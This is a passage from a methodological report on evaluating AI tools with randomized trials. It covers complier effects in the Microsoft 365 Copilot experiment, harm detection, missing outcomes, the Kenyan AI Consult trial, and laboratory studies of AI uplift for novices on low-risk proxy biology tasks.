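Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this quantity the local average treatment effect. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) sets out five assumptions under which dividing one difference by the other gives the average effect on compliers. If the assumptions fail, the result is only a ratio of two intention-to-treat effects. Two of them are easy to meet, since researchers control the randomization and can check that assignment changed how many people used AI. The other three are harder to meet in an AI trial.

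Assignment must affect results only by changing whether people use AI, a condition called the exclusion restriction. It fails if people lose motivation when they are denied the tool. Suppose disappointment stops 20 handlers in the comparison arm from clearing their backlog. That arm's success rate falls from 63% to 61%, so the intention-to-treat estimate rises from 6 to 8 points. Dividing by 0.6 turns this 2-point error into a 3.3-point error in the complier estimate, which rises from 10 to 13.3. If assignment had changed AI use for only 10% of handlers, the same 2-point error would have added 20 points to the complier estimate.

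Jones uses simple examples in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* to show that this condition is often likely to fail among people who would take the treatment in either arm or in neither. In an AI trial, handlers who always use AI may use a free chatbot in the comparison arm and the company's better assistant in the AI arm. If the company's assistant raises their success rate from 80% to 85%, the intention-to-treat estimate becomes 7 points and the complier estimate 11.7. The extra point is a benefit of offering the assistant, but the formula wrongly attributes it to the compliers. Handlers who never open the tool can cause the same problem if the training that comes with it teaches them a quicker way to work.

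The complier estimate assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, show that without some condition on how assignment changes people's participation, even a valid experiment may not identify any meaningful average effect. A handler might ignore an assistant on her desktop but try a chatbot out of annoyance when the company forbids it. In an extreme case, 30% of handlers are compliers who gain 10 points from AI, and 10% are contrarians who gain 40. The AI arm then does 1 point worse than the comparison arm (3 minus 4). Dividing by the difference in use between the arms (30% minus 10%) gives a complier effect of −5, although AI helps everyone who uses it. Contrarians are probably rare, but a heavily publicized ban could create some.

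Finally, one person's assignment must not affect another person's results. Imbens notes that statisticians and economists usually assume this, and cites an experiment in which the scale of job-training programmes substantially changed their average effect. Likewise, a complier effect estimated in an office where one handler in ten has the assistant may not hold once all of them have it.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 66 companies

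The definition of "use" also matters, because most people use an AI tool only some of the time. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave a random half of them a licence, which they did not have to use. The other half kept the tools they had, which could include ChatGPT. Microsoft, which employs three of the four researchers, supplied logs of how long people spent on each activity but not of what they wrote.

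Over 90% of workers with a licence tried Copilot at least once in the six months, but the median worker used it in only 39% of weeks. Dillon and colleagues estimated both the effect of having a licence and the complier effect of regular use, which they defined as use in at least half of the weeks.

| Outcome (hours a week unless stated) | Average before the trial | Effect of assignment | Estimated effect of regular use |
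|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Working time in email-free blocks of 30 minutes or more | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
| Scheduled video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Documents completed each week, among regular Word users | 0.76 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Hours from start to completion of a shared document, among regular Word users | 288 | −42 | −73 |

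A licence cut email time by 11%, and regular use cut it by an estimated 31%. An employer that bought 1,000 licences based on the larger figure would expect to save 3,560 hours of email a week, but would save 1,290 if its staff behaved like those in the trial.

The estimate for regular use probably overstates the benefit. Licences turned about 36% of workers into regular users (1.29 divided by 3.56), and the formula attributes the whole saving to them, including any time saved by people who used Copilot in, say, a third of the weeks. Suppose another 50% of workers became occasional users and saved half an hour a week each. They would account for 0.25 of the 1.29 hours, and the true saving for regular users would be about 2.9 hours instead of 3.56.

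Unlike the effect of assignment, the complier estimate depends on how researchers define a user. If Dillon and colleagues had counted anyone who had ever opened Copilot, the estimate would have been close to the effect of assignment, at roughly 1.4 hours. A stricter definition than the one they chose would have pushed it above 3.56 hours. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests, for example, counting people as compliant if they use the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, so researchers should fix it in advance and report the estimate for at least one other threshold.

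Even the 1.29 hours is an average over very different workplaces. Workers with licences used Copilot in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm explained 26% of the variation in use, while their industry explained less than 5%. The workers also weren't a random sample of each firm's staff. According to a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the experiment because each participant had only a 50% chance of a licence.

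The logs don't record whether people did anything useful with the time they saved. Dillon and colleagues found no clear change in time spent in meetings or in the number of documents completed, perhaps because changing either requires cooperation from colleagues, few of whom had Copilot. The median participant had just one close colleague with a licence.

### When the tool does harm

Low use and contamination shrink harmful effects as well as beneficial ones, so a trial designed to detect harm can lead a buyer to accept a dangerous tool.

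In the previous section's larger trial, wrongful refusals were 0.2 percentage points higher with the insurer's assistant. The interval ran from 0.5 points better to 0.9 worse, within the 1-point margin. If the logs and an amnesty survey showed that handlers used AI on 30% of claims in the AI arm and 10% in the comparison arm, the difference in use would be 20 points, or 0.2 as a proportion. Dividing the 0.2-point increase by that proportion gives a complier effect of 1 point. Its interval is about five times as wide, from 2.5 points better to 4.5 worse.

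The insurer can still conclude that offering the assistant, at the current level of use, keeps wrongful refusals within its limit, but not that the assistant is safe to use. If the insurer later made the assistant compulsory for 100,000 claims a year, and the effect was the same on all of them, the trial would be compatible with 4,500 extra wrongful refusals a year.

This problem is well known in non-inferiority trials, which test a treatment against such a margin. In comments on ICH's draft guidance on estimands, the drug-industry federation EFPIA (2018) said that including data from people who have stopped treatment is likely to bias such trials towards finding no difference. The final text, published by the European Medicines Agency as *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), acknowledges the problem and allows researchers to define an estimand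 that addresses it directly.

The traditional remedy is to add a per-protocol analysis and check whether the two results agree. According to the addendum, per-protocol results may be severely biased, and the earlier table shows how this could happen with AI. When the tool's effect on compliers was −10 points, the intention-to-treat estimate was −6 and the per-protocol estimate only −1.25. With a margin of 3 points, the per-protocol analysis would have made a harmful tool look acceptable.

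A non-inferiority trial of an AI tool should estimate the complier effect as well as the effect of assignment, and the tool should pass only if the intervals for both stay within the same margin. This takes a larger trial, because dividing by the difference in use between the arms widens the interval for the complier effect. If too few people used the tool for the complier effect to be informative, the researchers should report that the trial didn't test whether using it is safe.

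The complier effect can also be falsely reassuring. If people in the comparison arm become discouraged and make more mistakes, the AI arm will look safer by comparison, and dividing by the difference in use between the arms will magnify the error. Measuring harms such as wrongful refusals for a few weeks before the trial can help show whether the comparison arm got worse after assignment.

### Abandoned tools, private chatbots and updates

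How events after assignment affect the analysis depends on the question. The table applies the strategies from the ICH guidance to three events common in AI trials.

| Event | If the question is whether to offer the tool | If the question is what the tool does when people use it |
|---|---|---|
| A handler abandons the assistant | Treatment policy: count all her results in the AI arm | Principal stratum: estimate the complier effect |
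| A handler in the comparison arm uses a private chatbot | Treatment policy: count all her results in the comparison arm | Principal stratum, or hypothetical: estimate how she would have done without the chatbot |
| The supplier updates the model | Treatment policy: estimate the effect of the service as delivered | While on treatment: count only results from before the update |

Counting each person's results only for as long as she used the tool can overstate its benefit, because people tend to give up on a tool that isn't working for them. Suppose the assistant helps 400 of 500 handlers and slows down the other 100, who stop using it after a month. From the second month on, the AI arm's results would come only from the 400 it helps, and their average would be better than what the insurer got from all 500.

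Private chatbot use needs no special treatment if the comparator is usual practice. If the comparator is no AI, the hypothetical strategy requires researchers to replace the results of everyone who used a chatbot with a prediction of their results without it. That prediction is only as good as the researchers' understanding of why those people used one, so the complier effect is usually easier to defend.

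If an update reaches everyone on the same day, researchers can stop counting results in both arms on that date. If it reaches only some users, there is no common cutoff date, and cutting off each user's results when she gets the update could make the arms differ.

Suppliers often don't announce updates, so researchers may not have planned for them. According to *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of problems people have had applying the guidance, some think that treatment policy is the only strategy that can cover events nobody named in advance. That is a good reason to make it the default for a long trial of a commercial AI service. Usage records can support additional analyses. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that AI trials produce unusually rich logs of prompts and revisions, which researchers can use to check afterwards who used what. Paskov and colleagues add that such analysis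 can't substitute for a sound design.

### Missing outcomes

If a handler leaves the study and nobody records her results, none of the ICH strategies can supply the missing data, so researchers have to make an assumption about how she did.

Suppose that in the trial with 1,000 handlers in each arm, 100 in the AI arm abandoned the assistant and then left the study. Of the other 900, 620 cleared their backlog (68.9%). In the comparison arm, where no results are missing, 630 did (63%). If the missing handlers did as well as the other 900, the gain is 5.9 points. But people who gave up on the assistant may differ from those who kept using it, and according to the addendum, the assumption that they are alike will often be implausible.

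A better assumption is that the missing people succeeded at the same rate as those who stopped using the assistant but stayed in the study. If 55% of those people succeeded, then 55 of the missing 100 are counted as successes. The AI arm's total becomes 675, and the gain falls to 4.5 points.

A tipping point analysis then calculates how badly the missing people would have to have done to change the conclusion. The gain would disappear only if 10 or fewer of the 100 missing people had succeeded, which is hard to believe, but it would stop being statistically significant if fewer than about 52 had. The evidence for any benefit therefore depends on whether their success rate was 55% or 50%. Reporting these two thresholds is more informative than giving one adjusted estimate.

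Counting every missing person as a failure is simple, and it was reasonable in the laboratory trial with novices, where anyone who left had not completed the tasks. It makes less sense for an employee who only stopped answering a survey. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also advises watching for unequal dropout as a sign of harm. If people leave the AI arm twice as often as the comparison arm, the tool may be driving them away, and the researchers should find out why before adjusting for the difference.

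The best protection against missing results is to take outcomes from records that exist whether or not people cooperate, as the Copilot experiment did. Five of its 66 firms left before the planned 24 weeks ended, but data collection stopped for both arms at each of those firms. Dillon and colleagues compared workers only with others at the same firm, so the departures shortened data collection without leaving one arm with more missing results than the other.

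## A complete example from Kenyan primary care

Agweyu and colleagues published their trial of AI Consult in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They followed patients after the visit, lost contact with fewer than 1% of them, and kept outcome assessors blind to group assignment. But several of the published numbers are inconsistent with each other, and the main result is easy to misread.

### The tool and the two arms

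Penda Health gave its clinical officers a first version of AI Consult in February 2024. They had to click a button to get advice, and *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that they were using it in only 47% of visits eight months later. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that needs no click. When an officer finishes typing in a key field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal, but a red one opens a pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing.

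The trial tested this second version. Of the 103 officers, 52 had it switched on and 51 used the same record system with it switched off, so the comparison isolates the effect of the advice from that of the rest of the software. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, 9,691 patients took part, and each patient's arm depended on which officer saw them. Agweyu and colleagues identify the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, although enrolment began in April. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the date may be an error, or the model may have changed during the trial's first weeks.

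The officers knew which arm they were in, but the patients didn't. During consent, research assistants told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians, so expectations should have been similar in both arms. The assistants who telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 didn't know the arm either. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event from a summary that didn't identify the arm, and a third settled any disagreement that remained after discussion. The panel counted an event as a treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

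### Planning for half as many failures

The researchers expected 2% of patients in the comparison arm to have a treatment failure, and planned a trial that could detect a fall to 1%. They accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm and wanted an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it was real, which is called 80% power. The standard formula for comparing two percentages is:

patients per arm = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

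The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p1 at 0.02 and p2 at 0.01, the formula gives about 2,315 patients per arm, or 4,631 in total. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.5 gives 6,946, and dividing by 0.9 to allow for losing 10% of patients gives about 7,700. The target was 9,000 patients, or about 90 for each of 100 officers. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but rounding up to convenient numbers could account for much of it.

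A trial planned this way will probably miss any effect much smaller than a halving of the failure rate. If AI Consult had cut failures by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%, a trial of 9,000 patients would have had about a 29% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

Halving treatment failures was a lot to hope for. Korom and colleagues studied the same tool at Penda earlier in 2025 and found that it cut treatment errors by 13%. If every treatment failure starts with such an error, and the tool prevents serious and trivial errors at the same rate, failures would also fall by 13%, from 2% to 1.74%. The trial's researchers couldn't have planned around this finding, because the sponsor's summary of the protocol, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), came out in March, while the earlier study was still running.

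| Assumed effect on a 2% failure rate | Patients needed | Officers needed, at 90 patients each |
|---|---|---|
| Cut by half, to 1% | 7,700 | 86 |
| Cut by a quarter, to 1.5% | 36,000 | 400 |
| Cut by 13%, to 1.74% | 142,000 | 1,600 |

A larger trial would need more officers, and probably other clinic networks, because following the same 103 officers for longer wouldn't provide enough information. At the clustering the researchers assumed, those officers can never provide more information than about 18,000 individually assigned patients, and detecting a cut of a quarter takes about 21,600. Adjusting for each officer's earlier failure rate could reduce the number of officers needed.

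The researchers considered a bigger trial. PATH hired two independent academics to calculate how many patients it would take to detect a difference in serious events such as hospitalization and death. The academics estimated more than 100,000, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

### A result that changes direction

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison arm (2.0%). The odds ratio from these raw counts is about 1.08, which slightly favours the comparison arm. The published odds ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between officers. It is 0.77, which favours AI, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

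News reports used one figure or the other. The medical reference service epocrates gave the raw percentages and wrote that patient outcomes "didn't budge". NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, so listeners would be unlikely to realize that the AI arm had more failures.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. A likely reason is that patients were split unevenly between the arms within clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, had 1,088 patients in the AI arm and 401 in the comparison arm. Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. The researchers assigned officers in blocks of four, six or eight, and don't mention balancing the arms within each clinic. If the AI arm by chance had more patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, its raw total would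 look bad even if the tool helped at every clinic.

The published figures don't include the number of failures at each clinic, so this is an inference. The next table shows that it could work, using real patient numbers and an invented split of failures between Zimmerman and the other clinics.

| | Comparison arm | AI arm | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 28 failures in 401 patients (7.0%) | 59 in 1,088 (5.4%) | 0.76 |
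| The other 15 clinics | 66 in 4,253 (1.6%) | 43 in 3,605 (1.2%) | 0.77 |
| All clinics | 94 in 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 in 4,693 (2.2%) | 1.08 |

Zimmerman alone could explain the reversal only if treatment failed there more than four times as often as elsewhere, which seems like a lot. Smaller differences at several lopsided clinics could together produce the same reversal. A few busy officers with many failures could also explain it, because the raw totals count every patient equally, while the model attributes part of an unusual failure rate to the individual officer.

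Adjusting for clinic makes sense when chance has left the clinics so uneven, and the researchers did so in all their models. They estimate that AI Consult did better than usual care at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Adjusting for patients' characteristics as well moved the odds ratio to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). According to the notes to the results, those characteristics included the diagnosis, which complicates the adjustment because the AI may have influenced the officer's diagnosis.

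The abstract concludes that AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days" and that any benefit is probably modest. The first claim is too strong because the interval includes a 45% cut in the odds of failure as well as a small increase. The second is reasonable only in absolute terms. The estimated effect is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. Treatment fails for only about 20 in 1,000 patients, so preventing 13 failures would be a very large improvement.

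The failure rate in the comparison arm was 2.0%, exactly what the sample-size calculation assumed, and the rate in the AI arm was about twice the planned 1%. These figures conflict with Agweyu and colleagues' explanation that their limited precision was partly due to a lower failure rate than expected. The trial had roughly as many failures as it needed to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not nearly enough to detect a smaller benefit.

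### Who the analysis left out

Agweyu and colleagues describe the main analysis as intention-to-treat, but it leaves out 1,244 of the 10,591 eligible patients who had consented. They give the reasons in their published flow diagram.

| Reason | Patients left out |
|---|---|
| Saw an officer who hadn't consented to the trial | 570 |
| Saw officers from both arms | 306 |
| Had no matching medical record | 13 |
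| Saw several officers from the same arm | 254 (130 AI, 124 comparison) |
| Couldn't be reached | 90 (61 AI, 29 comparison) |
| Withdrew after being counted in an arm | 11 (4 AI, 7 comparison) |

The main text and the diagram give different accounts of the 254 excluded encounters. In the results section, Agweyu and colleagues write that they excluded them because it might be unclear which arm the patient belonged to. In the diagram, each of these patients saw officers from only one arm, so the arm was clear. There is also a conflict over patients who saw an officer from a different arm than the one first recorded. According to the methods section, they stay in the intention-to-treat analysis, but in the diagram the 306 mixed-arm patients are removed before the analysis began.

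The 254 excluded patients came almost equally from the two arms, so dropping them probably didn't favour either, but it could still have removed treatment failures. The researchers attribute the protocol deviations partly to shift changes and follow-up reviews, and a patient who isn't getting better is more likely to see a second officer. Altogether, 560 patients saw more than one officer. If treatment failed for one in ten of them, that would add 56 failures to the 196 in the analysis. Agweyu and colleagues could resolve this by publishing these patients' outcomes and an analysis that includes them.

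The trial's per-protocol analysis gives the same odds ratio of 0.77. This agreement offers little reassurance, because the per-protocol analysis drops only 33 more patients, all from the comparison arm. Some of the 33 may be among 45 cases in which a configuration error gave comparison-arm officers access to AI Consult. Those 45 cases are about 1% of that arm, too few to dilute the result much.

Earlier use of the tool may have mattered more. The study by Korom and colleagues ended on 18 April, four days before the trial began, and 57 of its 106 clinicians had used this version of AI Consult for up to 11 weeks. If the trial's randomization didn't account for this earlier use, about half of the comparison arm would have had recent practice with the tool. Korom and colleagues found signs that officers learned from it. The share of visits in which the first signal in any category was red fell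 from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the signals, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. If officers kept applying what they had learned after losing access, the two arms would have been more alike. Agweyu and colleagues don't mention the earlier assignments when they describe the randomization, so readers can't tell how large this effect might be.

### Better notes and neglected advice

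The clearest benefit was in the medical notes. The expert panel reviewed 2,000 encounters and rated the AI arm higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher in each case, and all three intervals excluded an odds ratio of 1.

Some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. AI Consult let officers copy suggestions into the record, so a note could contain a sensible plan that the model had written. The researchers found little difference in the specific decisions they examined. Among patients with a fever of 38 °C or more, officers made the right decision about antibiotics, including when to withhold them, for 42% in the AI arm and 46% in the comparison arm. Officers diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of the patients assessed for it in the AI arm and 5.5% in the comparison arm. Neither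 difference was statistically significant, and the antibiotic comparison covered only 315 patients. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI arm, while GPT-4o cost 4 cents per patient. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, and the 4 cents doesn't cover building the software or training people to use it.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases (92%), neutral in 40 and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought officers had good reason for their choice in only 284 cases. Of the other 716, at least 634 must have involved advice the panel considered sound. Officers therefore often failed to act on mostly good advice, which could help explain why better advice did so little for patients,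 although the review covers only red alerts.

Clinics also differ in how readily their staff use AI. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, officers at Zimmerman used the first version in 29% of consultations in July 2024, the lowest rate of any Penda clinic. Zimmerman later accounted for 23% of the trial's AI arm. If its officers remained less interested in the tool than officers elsewhere, the trial would have understated what more willing clinics could gain.

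### What the trial can say about safety

In the abstract, Agweyu and colleagues write that AI assistance "was safe". NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news release from a research centre involved in the trial, also calls the tool safe. In their discussion section, however, Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that finding no difference between the arms isn't evidence that they were equally safe. They also hadn't set a non-inferiority margin in advance.

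The trial can't rule out that AI Consult causes rare serious harm. There were 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths during the study, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. Fourteen patients in the AI arm and 17 in the comparison arm died or were hospitalized. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with nearly double the odds in the AI arm. By the rule of three, zero attributed cases among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,560. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be roughly 260 serious events, even assuming reviewers can recognize every event the tool causes.

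The red-alert review also has a gap, because it can reveal bad advice from the tool but not missed warnings. An officer who sees a green signal may stop looking for problems. Korom and colleagues describe three incidents in their AI group in which the tool failed to suggest a safer course, including one where a woman in early pregnancy was given an unsuitable drug. To measure how often the tool misses a needed warning, the panel would need to review a random sample of visits with green signals.

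Even a low rate of unsafe advice per alert would also affect many visits at scale. If red alerts appear in 35% of visits, the rate for the first signal at the end of the earlier study, and 4.2% of them give poor advice, as in the trial, Penda's officers would have to recognize and reject such advice in about 5,900 visits a year. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon who wasn't involved in the trial, told NPR that oversight has to stay active after an AI tool is approved.

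### The earlier study in the same clinics

Korom and colleagues reported much more impressive results a year before the trial came out. They gave AI Consult to about half of the officers in each of 15 Penda clinics. They give the total as 39,849 visits in their abstract, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors checked the notes from 5,666 visits for clinically meaningful errors, without knowing which officers had AI.

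| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Efforts to increase use | Coaching and performance rankings from March | None added for the trial |
| Main outcome | Errors that doctors found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
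| Patients reached afterwards | About 39% | About 99% |
| Funder | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | Gates Foundation |

OpenAI also selected the doctors who rated the notes. It had no role in the later trial's design or analysis, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Two of the trial's researchers hold stock options in Penda.

In UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a reviewer warned that the error reductions may be inflated, because the error rates without AI were unusually high and the method of measuring diagnostic errors wasn't standard. The doctors did find treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, judging by Korom and colleagues' estimate that it prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits. A high starting rate inflates the number of errors prevented, such as the 29,000 treatment errors a year that they calculate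 for Penda, but not necessarily the percentage reduction.

The reliance on notes is a more serious weakness. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without it. An officer who asked the same questions but wrote down more of the answers would appear to make fewer errors. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking and examination errors, which depend most on how much the officer writes down. When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to 22%. They acknowledge that a language model may favour notes that another language model helped improve.

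In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients whose officers had AI weren't feeling better at the follow-up call, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Korom and colleagues also found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3%). They suggest that patients judge their care partly by whether they get the medicine they wanted. In the trial, a patient who rightly went home without antibiotics could likewise have returned a few days later with the same cold, and the panel might have counted that as a treatment failure.

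In *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, Okumu (2026) criticized the enthusiasm about the earlier study and warned against celebrating before the evidence was complete. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior researcher, still expects tools like this to have an "important incremental effect". He told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that 14 days may be too short to see the benefits, and that Penda's regular audits and high standards left little room for improvement.

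Treatment errors in 57% of visits are hard to reconcile with high standards. Treatment failed for just 2% of patients in the trial, which fits with that error rate only if most of the errors do no visible harm within two weeks. If so, even a tool that prevents many errors will barely change the failure rate. It might still prevent harm that takes longer to appear, such as damage from untreated high blood pressure, but neither study followed patients long enough to find out.

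The coaching is another reason to expect different results elsewhere. In the first month of the earlier study, before the coaching began, the tool cut treatment errors by 4.3%, and the confidence interval included no effect. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The reduction rose to 12.7%, but Penda had also made the software faster during the first month, so the coaching may not explain the whole increase. A health ministry that installs AI Consult without either improvement should expect a reduction closer to 4.3%.

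## Testing whether AI helps people cause harm

The Kenyan trial enrolled the clinicians who would use AI Consult and the patients they would treat. Researchers can't run a similar pragmatic trial to test whether AI helps people make weapons, because they can't recruit terrorists or let anyone carry out an attack. The average effect a pragmatic trial measures could also hide the help AI gives to a rare, capable attacker.

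Researchers therefore use proxies. Volunteers take the place of attackers, and harmless tasks or written plans take the place of attacks.

### Choosing the people and the tasks

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for volunteers representing attackers with little training. For biological weapons, for example, volunteers had to have passed a college course in a relevant life science but not completed a degree in the field. Each volunteer also received a page about an imaginary attacker's life and motives, which may help them play the part but can't give them an attacker's persistence or fear of arrest.

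Choosing the task is just as hard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, sets out five requirements:

- It must be safe, even if participants make the mistakes that novices are likely to make.
- Very few people should be able to finish it without AI, or there is no room for AI to help.
- It should resemble what the imagined attacker would have to do, with the equipment that person would have.
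- It should come in separate parts, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.
- Success should depend on a measurement rather than an observer's opinion.

In the pilot, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine biological procedure, five with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five with the internet alone. Within two attempts, four of the five with AI succeeded, and so did three of the five without it. If the same seven people would have succeeded in either group, chance alone would put at least four of them in the AI group half the time. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

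The Los Alamos researchers argue that people and circumstances vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense in such studies. But variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and a larger trial was possible.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran that larger trial, the laboratory study of 153 novices whose design scored low on pragmatism earlier in this report. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use mid-2025 AI models along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus, but the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks unconnected so that no one's work could produce anything dangerous.

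The researchers took more care to keep AI out of the comparison arm than most employers could. Participants worked on supplied devices, and filters blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the internet-only arm. The arms worked in separate rooms. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm admitted using AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Even if a few others used AI without reporting it, that little use couldn't have hidden a large effect.

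The researchers also blocked email and messaging in both arms and let participants read online forums but not post. Outside a laboratory, a novice without AI could ask people for help, so these limits may have put the internet-only arm at an unrealistic disadvantage and made AI look more useful than it is.

Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people judging their work didn't. Two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed those from different arms before assessment.

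The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved this. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes would have put the AI arm ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
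| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI would make success at a typical task like these 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the true ratio has a 95% chance of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. For the full core sequence, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio is below 1, because it also uses results from the tasks on which the AI arm did better. The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI provides a modest benefit, but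 this is weaker evidence than the primary result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through to the end of the task. Using a second model that accounts for this, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

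The results also suggest that a few able people accounted for most of the full completions. In the internet-only arm, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were independent, about 2% would have done both, but at least 6.6% did. The corresponding figures in the AI arm are about 3% and 5.2%. People like these matter most when the concern is misuse, and a trial of this size includes only a handful of them.

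### Two analyses of the cell-growing task

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, and Hong and colleagues analysed that task in two ways.

| | With AI | Without AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomized | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing an advantage for AI at least this large if AI made no difference. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, only the second result is statistically significant, but it is the weaker evidence because it comes from a per-protocol analysis. That analysis included only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. Only 4 of the 25 people excluded had succeeded at the task, compared with 91 of the 128 included.

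Both P values also come from one-sided tests, which test only whether AI helped. A two-sided test, which also tests whether AI made performance worse, would give about 0.05 for the regular attenders. This was one of four tasks that the researchers tested separately without adjusting for the number of tests. With four independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. The strictest common adjustment would require a P value below 0.0125, and both P values are well above that.

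Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI access "did improve cell culture performance". The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which gives this claim some further support. But a 14-point gain with a P value of 0.059 is better described as a promising result that needs repeating.

### What the null result can exclude

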